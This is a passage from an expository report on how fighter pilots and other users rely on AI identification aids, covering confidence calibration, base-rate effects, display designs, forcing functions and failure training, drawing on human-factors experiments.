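Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three of their experiments. The researchers used how often participants shot enemies and friends to calculate how ready they were to shoot, then compared that readiness with the best level for the aid's reliability. If silence means an enemy 80% of the time with one aid and 60% with another, people should be readier to shoot at a silent target with the first. Someone equally ready with both is over-relying on the second aid, under-relying on the first, or both.

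In the first experiment, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, but those who were told the true figure trusted and relied on the aid appropriately. Those who did not know the figure trusted and relied on the aid less, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023). Stating an aid's reliability can therefore correct disuse as well as overtrust.

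In the second experiment, varying how participants activated the aid and what form its answer took changed their trust but generally not their reliance. The third compared ways of showing the aid's reliability. Participants told enemies from friends better when a graphic dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability was shown as part of the identification signal instead of separately. In a cockpit, this would favour changing the look of the "hostile" symbol over putting a number elsewhere on the screen. However, a symbol that fades too much could hide a dangerous contact.

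Knowing that an aid is reliable doesn't always help people tell targets from non-targets. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) studied 12 expert analysts who searched radar images with automatic target recognition. When the aid was more reliable, the analysts found more real targets but also marked more false ones, because they had become more willing to call something a target without getting better at recognising one.

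The rifle experiments also show why the type of error matters. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), 12 soldiers used an identification aid that was 100% or 60% reliable. Its reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets they shot at, but not how many threats they missed. With so few soldiers, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest effect on missed threats.

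An aid that only points out people can also influence how users identify them. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (2017), 28 soldiers used software that was more likely to detect enemies, more likely to detect friends, or equally likely to detect both. The software improved detection. In *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands told Motherboard that participants who knew about the aid's bias tended to identify targets in line with it. That is sensible up to a point. If software highlights 90% of enemies and 45% of friends, an enemy is twice as likely as a friend to be highlighted, but that is far too little evidence to justify a shot.

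In a more recent experiment, a changing threat estimate did little to improve soldiers' accuracy. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested 36 American soldiers in virtual reality and analysed data from 29. A figure walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres, wearing friendly camouflage, enemy camouflage or a blend. The soldier saw a box around the figure, either plain or with a threat estimate shown as a filled bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate updated ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

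The researchers found little evidence that either estimate changed the overall error rate, but the display did change how soldiers judged distant figures in unblended camouflage. With the plain box, about 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" answers, so they were cautious about calling someone an enemy. With the dots, the error rates were 33% and 37%. The ranges of uncertainty are wide, but the loss of caution is worrying because pilots fighting beyond visual range depend on the display even more than those soldiers did.

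### What calibrated confidence means

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that calls made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) notes that showing confidence has repeatedly helped people rely on AI appropriately. But the benefit depends on good calibration, which is often hard to achieve, and models can be wrong with high confidence.

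Engineers often measure the mismatch with expected calibration error. They sort a model's calls into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (calls in group ÷ all calls) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model makes 1,000 calls:

| Average confidence | Calls | Correct | Gap | Contribution to the error |
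|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 90% | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 200 | 50% | 10 points | 2 points |

The expected calibration error is 4.5 percentage points. A low error doesn't guarantee a useful model. If half of all contacts are hostile, a model that gives every contact a 50% chance of being hostile has an error of zero but doesn't distinguish hostile contacts from the others.

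An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 contacts use a new radar, and the model labels them with 95% confidence but gets only 30% right. Those contacts add at most 1.3 points to the total error, but they may matter most in the first week of a war.

### When the mix of contacts changes

A model that was perfectly calibrated in testing can be badly miscalibrated on patrol if the base rate of threats changes, even if every aircraft sends the same signals as before. The base rate also determines how often an alarm is true.

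Suppose engineers test a model on 1,000 hostile and 1,000 friendly aircraft, and it labels 90 of the hostile aircraft and 10 of the friendly ones "90% hostile". Ninety of those 100 labels are right, so the confidence is calibrated. The squadron then flies where only one aircraft in ten is hostile, so 2,000 contacts include 200 hostile and 1,800 friendly aircraft. The model still gives the label to 9% of hostile aircraft and 1% of friendly ones, or 18 of each, so the label is now right only 50% of the time.

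The general rule uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = stated odds × (odds of a hostile contact now ÷ odds of a hostile contact in testing)

Here, the stated odds are 9 to 1, the odds in testing were 1 to 1 and the odds now are 1 to 9, so the adjusted odds are 1 to 1. The table shows what other calls from the same model would mean.

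| Confidence on the display | One in 100 hostile | One in 10 hostile | Nine in 10 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5% | 14% | 93% |
| 90% | 8% | 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 50% | 92% | 99.9% |

The model overstates the probability that a contact is hostile where hostile contacts are rare and understates it where they are common. Software can correct for this using an estimate of the current share of hostile contacts, but a wrong estimate can make the model's confidence less accurate. Over Iraq in 1994, the F-15 pilots did not expect friendly helicopters, so a correction based on their briefing would have raised the estimated probability that the Black Hawks were hostile.

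The pilot also has to know whether the software has already adjusted for the base rate. If it has reduced a 90% call to 50% because few enemies are in the area, a pilot who discounts the number again for the same reason would arrive at 10%. The software could avoid this by showing the strength of the evidence separately, for example as "this signal is nine times as likely from a hostile aircraft". That statement stays true when the mix of aircraft changes, although the pilot or the software still has to combine it with the base rate.

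### New emitters, deception and retraining

The correction works only if hostile and friendly aircraft still produce the signals that the engineers tested. An unfamiliar emitter breaks that assumption, and a learned classifier may confidently match it to a known type. The model is least certain near the boundaries between types, so it can be confident about a new signal that lies far from them. High confidence then means only that the signal resembles one known type much more than the others, and the signal may not resemble any of them closely.

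An enemy can deceive a model even if it is calibrated on every natural signal. Suppose two of every 100 contacts labeled "98% friendly" are enemies. The confidence is correct on average, but an enemy who works out what those two had in common can deliberately produce the same signals, and the label would then be wrong for every aircraft that did so. Engineers can't estimate this risk from the average error, because the enemy chooses which signals to send.

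Retraining between sorties, as in Project Overwatch, can correct a model's mistakes but also change what its confidence scores mean. A new version might be as accurate as the old one but report 95% confidence where the old one reported 80%. Engineers would need about 380 independent calls made at 90% confidence to check, to within three percentage points, that such calls are right 90% of the time. They are unlikely to have that many for an emitter they first recorded that morning. If an automated tool labelled the recordings, its mistakes could appear in both the training data and the test data, and the new model would be scored as correct when it repeated them.

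### Five displays for one doubtful contact

The table shows five ways to present the contact from the start of this section, with reading times based on three words or numbers per second.

| Design | What the pilot reads | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Hostile 48% | Under 1 second |
| Coarse category | Hostile, low confidence | 1 second |
| Ranked list | Hostile fighter 48. Friendly fighter 41. Something else 11. | 3 seconds |
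| Evidence for and against | For hostile: radar signal, no IFF reply. For friendly: Link 16 symbol nearby, homeward course. | 5 seconds |
| Explicit unknown | Unknown: hostile or friendly fighter | 2 seconds |

A confidence percentage is quick to read and lets the pilot apply different standards to different decisions. If killing a friend is 19 times as bad as missing a chance to shoot an enemy, the pilot should fire only when the AI's confidence that the target is an enemy exceeds 95%, but might turn to investigate at 48%. However, a percentage looks equally precise whether thousands of tests support it or very few.

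Showing confidence as a category avoids false precision but makes small differences look large. If "high confidence" starts at 80%, contacts at 79% and 81% look different although the AI's confidence in them is almost the same. Gardony's row of dots had a milder form of this problem because it rounded 75% up to eight dots out of ten. Categories also need new cutoffs when the mix of contacts changes.

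The ranked list is the simplest design that shows a close second possibility. Users may still anchor on the first entry. A list of aircraft types can also split "friendly" among several entries, but adding up the friendly entries and the hostile entries separately would solve that problem.

An explicit "unknown" avoids anchoring the pilot on a hostile label, but it can have several causes. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, distinguishes four: the evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to a different aircraft, the sources may conflict, or the true identity may not be on the list of possibilities.

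In the transferable belief model, software can assign some belief to "any of these" and some to "none of these". Suppose one sensor gives 0.6 to "hostile" and leaves 0.4 undecided, while another gives 0.7 to "friendly" and leaves 0.3 undecided. Combining them means multiplying each pair of values:

- hostile: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- friendly: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
- undecided: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12
- conflict: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

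Many methods would remove the conflict and scale up the remaining values, here to 48% friendly, 31% hostile and 21% undecided, which would hide from the pilot that the two sensors largely contradict each other. If the 0.42 conflict stays visible, the pilot knows that a sensor may be faulty, the sensors may be tracking different aircraft, or the contact may be something new. Unlike a bare "unknown", the label "Unknown: sensors conflict" would give the pilot something to check.

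### Miller's proposal to replace the recommendation

Most decision aids give an answer and then justify it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller instead proposed "evaluative AI", in which the software gives evidence for and against each hypothesis and the person decides. Without a recommended answer, the pilot has one less thing to anchor on. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best in some applications, such as making decisions at scale.

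Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on "weight of evidence", which measures how much each fact favours one hypothesis over another. A cockpit display might show, with invented numbers, that the radar signal is 9 times as likely if the contact is hostile as if it is friendly, the missing IFF reply is 10 times as likely if it is hostile, and the nearby Link 16 symbol is 30 times as likely if it is friendly. If the three facts are independent, they favour "hostile" by 9 × 10 ÷ 30, or 3 to 1. Where one contact in ten is hostile, this one would then have a 25% chance of being hostile.

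In Le's experiments, people who saw the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who got recommendations. They also rejected its help slightly more often when it would have been useful. For a pilot, that could mean fewer shots at friendly aircraft but a few more missed enemy aircraft.

Overall accuracy would not reveal such a trade. Suppose 100 contacts are hostile and 100 are friendly. With one display, pilots miss 10 enemies and shoot 10 friends. With another, they miss two enemies and shoot 18 friends. Both are 90% accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separately measured how well 290 participants could tell texts that contained a theme from texts that didn't, and how ready they were to answer "yes". Participants worked either without AI or with one of four AI designs, including a recommendation alone and evidence without a recommendation.

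Zhang and colleagues' study of 32 professional pilots suggests that evidence and recommendations can work together. The pilots had to choose alternative airports after emergencies. One version of the software recommended up to three airports. Another made no recommendation but marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, at nearby airports throughout the flight. A third marked problems during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency, and a fourth had no AI.

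The continuous marking helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when the marking came with recommendations. A fighter display could similarly mark an old Link 16 position or a missing IFF reply from the moment of detection, before it labels the contact. But an airliner usually reaches an emergency after a long period of calm, whereas a fighter may detect a contact only 100 seconds before it has to fire.

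### Time, clutter and tests with fighter pilots

Weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends evaluative AI for important decisions when the person has time to explore the options. Identifying a contact is an important decision, but the pilot often doesn't have that time. The pilot would need about five seconds just to read the evidence in the table, and more time to weigh it.

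Clutter also limits these displays. Fighter pilots who have to handle more than about eight to ten items of information may no longer be able to combine them and still fly accurately. A ranked list of three possibilities for each of 12 contacts would add 36 entries. The display could show alternatives only for the contact the pilot has selected, or only when the top two have similar confidence scores. The second option would draw attention to the doubtful contacts, but it would hide the alternatives whenever the model gave a wrong answer a high confidence score.

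*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a map display for ground commanders that hides details until the user points at a symbol. It also describes a simulated battle that paused at decision points so that researchers could assess users' understanding. A pilot with both hands on the controls would need another way to call up the details and would have to read them during the fight.

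Experiments have given fighter aircrew numerical confidence but have not compared ways of showing it. In Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator, every participant saw the same kind of confidence score, so the results don't show whether the score improved their decisions. The French aircrew in Marchand's experiment saw a reliability percentage for each adviser but had to choose between the two, so it could not test whether evidence for a second hypothesis would have made them hold fire.

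## Explanations when there are only seconds, and keeping the pilot's judgment independent

A pilot who reaches a judgment separately is a better check on an AI. Suppose an AI misidentifies 5% of contacts. If a pilot working separately catches 80% of those errors, misidentifications go uncaught for 1% of contacts. If the pilot follows the AI, the figure is 5%.

The check is weaker if the pilot reads the same faulty sensor as the AI. Suppose a shared fault causes half of the AI's errors, and the pilot catches none of those but 80% of the rest. Then the pilot misses AI errors on 3% of contacts, 2.5% because of the shared fault and 0.5% for other reasons. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argue that a person and an AI would ideally share as few mistakes as possible, and that similar accuracy alone does not make them good partners.

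People can easily mistake agreement for independent confirmation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the same model's assessments from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not those two assessments agreed.

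Showing participants the assessments reduced the share of AI errors they caught from 37.5% to 25% when the assessments agreed, but had almost no effect when they disagreed. A cockpit display that listed "radar: hostile" and "signal analysis: hostile" could likewise make a pilot less likely to catch an AI error, even if both lines came from one antenna.

### Airline pilots choosing where to land

Zhang and colleagues compared recommendations, continuous marking of airport problems, both together, and no AI. They also tested whether the software's advice displaced the pilots' own thinking. Eight pilots used each of the four versions, and each pilot faced three emergencies in an Airbus A320 simulator while thinking aloud.

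In the first two emergencies, an engine failure and a passenger's heart attack, nearly all the pilots chose the same airport with or without AI. In the third, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The AI recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for other Hamburg-bound flights diverting there too and filling it up. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI took into account only what its table showed. They counted pilots who chose Hanover without thinking about the traffic as over-relying on the AI.

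| Support | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous marking | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

The rise from one pilot to six is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). In the group given only recommendations, just two pilots thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to consider the options for themselves.

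The evidence that continuous marking protects pilots is much weaker. If adding it to recommendations made no difference, a gap at least as large as six against three would still occur about 16% of the time. The marking also influenced pilots by showing slightly wet runways, including Berlin's, in red. Many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. Seven of the eight pilots without AI chose Berlin.

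The AI did save time. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those without. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this difference was less certain (p = 0.073). Many of them had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

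Preparation helped less when the pilots faced a kind of emergency they had not planned for, or when they first had to spend several minutes securing an engine. A fighter pilot's plan could similarly lose its value when a new contact appears.

### Do explanations cure over-reliance?

An explanation might help a pilot reject wrong advice, but it can also make the advice more convincing. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered law school admission test questions. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on the beer reviews and test questions but more accurate on the book reviews. The researchers suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews without help. Overall, explanations did not help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence.

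Experiments from 2026 had similar results. In the used-car study, written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of AI errors they caught went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Participants made more correct decisions because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance mostly when the predictions were wrong, and accuracy hardly changed.

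Professional experience offers limited protection against wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with members of the public on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong label without a reason, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When the AI gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. A pilot can check the explanation "no friendly track within 10 kilometres" by glancing at the Link 16 picture, but cannot check "pulse pattern resembles radar type X" in flight. The second explanation can therefore persuade the pilot without helping them find a mistake.

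Explanations may also reduce disuse, since more detail about the target removed the Israeli personnel's preference for information from officers. The extra trust in the AI would be an improvement only where the AI deserved it.

### Advice under time pressure

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested how the order of judgment and advice affects decisions made in a hurry. In their second experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's advice with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

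| Condition | Accuracy score | Seconds per puzzle | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, AI first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, AI first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Timer, no AI | 51% | 44 | – |

With a timer, people who saw the advice first followed more of the flawed advice but scored almost as well, partly because an inferior medicine earned half marks. They also finished about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with 22. That speed helps someone with a queue of patients, but a pilot may make only a few such decisions in a flight, so avoiding one serious mistake can matter more than saving time on each. However, a pilot who takes the extra 14 seconds could lose the first shot.

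On hard puzzles, answering first raised accuracy from 55% to 70% for the half of participants who relied most on flawed advice, but made little difference for the others. In the first experiment, people who had worked against a timer kept their hurried habits after it disappeared. Pilots who learn to accept advice immediately when they have five seconds to decide might do the same when they have a minute.

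*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) adds to the concern about haste. Its 28 participants, who were doing pathology assessments, gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. More experienced participants gave it less weight. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer when more was at stake but tended, if anything, to defer more to wrong advice.

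Time pressure can also make people ignore good advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments. In one, people saw an AI's prediction first, and those with less time adjusted less when it was wrong. In the other, people answered first, and those with less time were less willing to switch to the AI's answer. People under time pressure seem to stick with whichever judgment came first. A pilot who has already decided that an aircraft is hostile may therefore be slow to accept the AI's correct advice that it is friendly.

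### Answering first, waiting and asking

Cognitive forcing measures make people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. According to the paper, people often found the most effective measures frustrating.

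Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such measures. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or pressing a button.

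| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation at once | 64% | 8% |
| One of the three forcing measures | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The forcing measures more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, accuracy was 57% with forcing measures, 56% when people saw the advice at once, and 42% without AI. The three measures did not differ significantly. If they really are similar, a button is the most attractive for a cockpit because it takes far less time than a 30-second wait.

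Forcing measures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested delayed AI advice on 35 clinicians whose work involves urgent decisions. The clinicians heard reports on simulated injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The reports lasted 91 seconds on average, and the clinicians had 30 more seconds to finish. In half the cases, the AI's recommendations appeared only when the report ended.

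In those cases, clinicians' odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI. However, they made about a third of their final decisions before the recommendation appeared. When clinicians had entered a wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, they corrected the answer in only 15 of 66 instances. The delay left clinicians to judge for themselves, but much of the good advice went unused. The recommendations may not explain all of the improvement, because final answers given before they appeared were also more accurate than those given without AI (64% against 56%).

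Alternatively, the pilot could mark a contact as friendly or hostile, and the AI could alert the pilot only if it disagrees. Suppose the pilot is right 80% of the time and the AI 95%, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on 23% of contacts, and the AI would usually be right in those cases, so the alert would deserve attention. For the other 77%, the pilot would see only a sign that the AI had completed its check.

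A captain in the diversion study described doing something similar with first officers. He avoids saying which airport he prefers, so that the first officer's answer can expose a mistake in the captain's thinking.

### Before the mission, in a glance and in debriefing

Before a mission, pilots have time to learn an agent's general habits, including where its tactics are weak. One method for revealing those habits is reward decomposition, which *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (2023) applies to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent typically estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring and picks the highest total. Reward decomposition splits that total into parts with a meaning, as in this invented example:

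| Action | Position behind opponent | Safety from opponent's weapons | Safety from the ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving turn | 8 | 1 | −3 | 6 |
| Level turn | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |

The agent chooses the diving turn, and the parts show that it is accepting more danger from the ground and the opponent to gain a better position. A pilot who sees this pattern in many simulated fights knows to watch the agent's height. The 2024 paper *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* looks beyond single choices to the strengths and weaknesses of an agent's tactics in different scenarios. Both papers present the method mainly as a way to evaluate and debug agents, which doesn't show that pilots who see the explanations make better decisions.

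Pilots can also learn by flying with and against trained agents, which *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj and Schneider, 2025) makes possible by connecting the agents to a widely used defence simulator. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes an assistant that uses manuals to answer questions about tactics without an internet connection. Three Brazilian fighter pilots gave its answers average ratings of 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5, depending on the language model, but thought the passages it retrieved could be more relevant. The assistant could help a pilot prepare, but it only explains what the manuals recommend and can't explain why a particular agent acts as it does.

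A pilot in flight has to be able to understand an explanation at a glance. It should name one fact the pilot can check or act on, preferably one pilots already use. Wang, Tu and colleagues move toward this in *Explainable Basic-Fighter-Maneuver Decision Support Scheme for Piloting Within-Visual-Range Air Combat* by starting from a database of engagements and the features pilots rely on when choosing a manoeuvre.

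Debriefing allows time to go through the AI's full reasons and the alternatives it rejected, and to check whether the stated reasons are true. A language model could turn an agent's calculations into plain sentences, but Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues stress that such explanations must match how the agent decides. An instructor could test this by replaying a recorded contact with one fact changed. If the AI labeled the contact "hostile" because there was no IFF reply, adding a reply should make the label less certain. If the label stays just as certain, the missing reply was probably not the reason, and a pilot who believed the explanation would misunderstand how the AI decides.

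### Five seconds or a minute

A pilot with five seconds to evade a missile has no time to decide independently before seeing the AI's cue, to wait, or to read the reasons for it. Following the cue at once usually makes sense, because an unnecessary turn loses a good position while a late one can be fatal. Pilots can examine the reasons for such cues before and after the mission.

A cue to fire may also leave the pilot only five seconds to respond, but following a wrong one can kill an ally. The pilot therefore has to identify the contact independently before the cue appears, so that the cue only adds advice about when to shoot. The software could enforce this by withholding the cue until the pilot has recorded an identification, though the pilot would sometimes lose a good shot as a result.

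With a minute to identify a contact, the pilot could reasonably answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Choosing between "friendly", "hostile" and "unknown" might take only a few seconds once the pilot has checked IFF and Link 16, although the 14 extra seconds from the puzzle experiment may not apply to this task. A fixed 30-second wait would use at least half the available time. Giving reasons on request suits this decision better, provided they are short and the pilot can check them.

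The software would have to hold back both "friendly" and "hostile" labels for the same few seconds. If it showed "friendly" labels immediately, since they can prevent a fatal mistake, and delayed only the "hostile" ones, the pilot would soon learn that no label meant the AI had not found the contact friendly, and would no longer be judging independently. With a dozen contacts on the display, a pilot could not give a judgment on each one before seeing its label, so it would be sensible to require this only for a contact the pilot is preparing to shoot at.

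## Training pilots on the AI's failures

When a pilot's own identification differs from the AI's, the pilot has to decide which one to believe. Knowing how the AI tends to fail makes that easier, but a good AI fails so rarely that pilots learn little about its failures from ordinary flying. In laboratory experiments, people who saw an aid make mistakes during training checked it more carefully afterwards. The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of mistake they had seen.

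### How long it takes to see an error

If an AI is wrong on a share e of contacts and its errors are independent of each other, then

chance of seeing no error in n recommendations = (1 − e)ⁿ

If 5% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, a pilot has a 49% chance of seeing no error in 14 recommendations. The pilot would need to see 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The number of recommendations needed grows quickly as the AI improves.

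| AI's error rate | Recommendations for at least a 50% chance of seeing an error | Recommendations for at least a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

Slides from a 2021 National Academies event describe a failure rate of 0.1% as "never" for the typical user. At that rate, a squadron of 30 pilots who each receive 100 recommendations will see about three failures in total. A shared log could teach all the pilots about failures that most of them will never see themselves.

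These figures assume that the pilot recognises every error, but after a shot beyond visual range, the pilot may never learn what the target was. A pilot who learns the truth about only half the contacts would need 119 recommendations instead of 59. If a fifth of the AI's errors are friendly aircraft labelled "hostile", those make up 1% of recommendations, and even a pilot who recognises every error would need 299 to see that particular kind.

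Real errors also come in clusters, because an unfamiliar radar can cause an error every time it appears. A pilot might see no errors in a year of training and several on the first day of a war.

### The first failure

People tend to handle an aid's first failure badly because they have no experience of it failing. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had participants diagnose faults in a simulated process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then gave either wrong advice or none. Missing advice slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more.

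A missing alert can be harder to notice than a false alarm when nothing else prompts the person to look. In Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse when their workload was high.

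The two results probably differ because Wickens's participants already had a fault to diagnose, while Foroughi's had to notice an event that no display had flagged. A pilot can face either situation, because the AI can fail on a contact the pilot is already examining or on one the pilot has not noticed.

### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

In an experiment published by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008, 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others heard only that it might fail. Those who had seen the failures later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, although they still did not check everything.

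About one participant in five followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, and those who did had generally checked the aid less. The experiment showed that experiencing failures improved checking, but with only about five of these commission errors in total, it could not reliably measure how many the experience prevented.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gives better evidence on that point, from a larger experiment. In it, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with the help of an automated diagnostic aid. The researchers warned every student that the aid was imperfect and told them to always check its diagnoses. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Every student then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

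Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen an earlier failure. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

In the groups that worked with the aid longest, students who had seen the early failure checked 97.4% of the information needed to confirm its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take measurably longer. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and partly recovered as the aid kept working, but they went on checking. This is encouraging for training because it suggests one failure can create a lasting habit of checking without an equally lasting loss of trust.

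Checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at everything they needed to reject it, but four of those five apparently did not take the information in. A pilot could likewise open the Link 16 page out of habit and not notice the friendly symbol, so an instructor who only counted how often pilots opened the page would miss the problem.

Experience with one kind of failure also gave little protection against another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, also from 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey told 24 students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters gave these students feedback so they would know what it had missed. In the test, the aid missed two more faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

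| | Only heard that the aid could fail | Also saw it miss faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

Students who had experienced failures in training did much better at the first unreported fault than those who had only heard about them. By the second fault, the second group had nearly caught up, apparently because they had now experienced one too. A pilot may not survive a first failure in flight, which is a good reason to simulate it first.

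But when the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Seeing the aid miss faults had made students watch more closely while it was silent, but not check its diagnoses more. The earlier training with wrong diagnoses improved checking of diagnoses but not monitoring during silence. Pilots using an AI that both picks out contacts and identifies them would need practice with failures of each function.

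Telling people about an aid's weaknesses can still help if the information is specific. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021) describes people searching for underwater mines with an automatic recognition system. Those who knew the system's false-alarm rate trusted it more than those who did not. They were also about equally ready to report a mine whether the system gave few false alarms or many. Pilots can use a figure like this to judge how much weight to give an alert, but they can do little with a general warning that the AI can fail.

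The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments support the first conclusion if "simple practice" means repeated use of an aid that works. They support the second only in the sense that training did not eliminate the errors. A fall from nine in 44 to two in 44 would still be worthwhile.

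### Practising the check itself

Pilots also have to be good at checking the AI's recommendations. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) trained this skill in French military aircrew with an average age of 24. Forty of them flew a fast, low route in virtual reality for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, a cockpit display showed a target proposal, supposedly from a drone, consisting of a picture and a short statement about where the target lay relative to a reference point. The aircrew had up to ten seconds to judge whether the statement matched the picture, and half the statements were wrong.

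Eighteen of the aircrew then spent about 45 minutes at an ordinary computer judging 160 more proposals. After each answer, they saw for five seconds whether they had been right, along with a compass that helped them work out the directions. The other 22 had no practice. Everyone repeated the flight a day later.

| | Practice group, before | Practice group, after | No practice, before | No practice, after |
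|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 48% | 25% | 51% | 43% |
| Seconds to respond | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Workload score | 14.0 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 13.2 |

The practice group improved significantly more in accuracy and speed. Reported workload fell by a similar amount in both groups, probably because everyone was getting used to the simulator.

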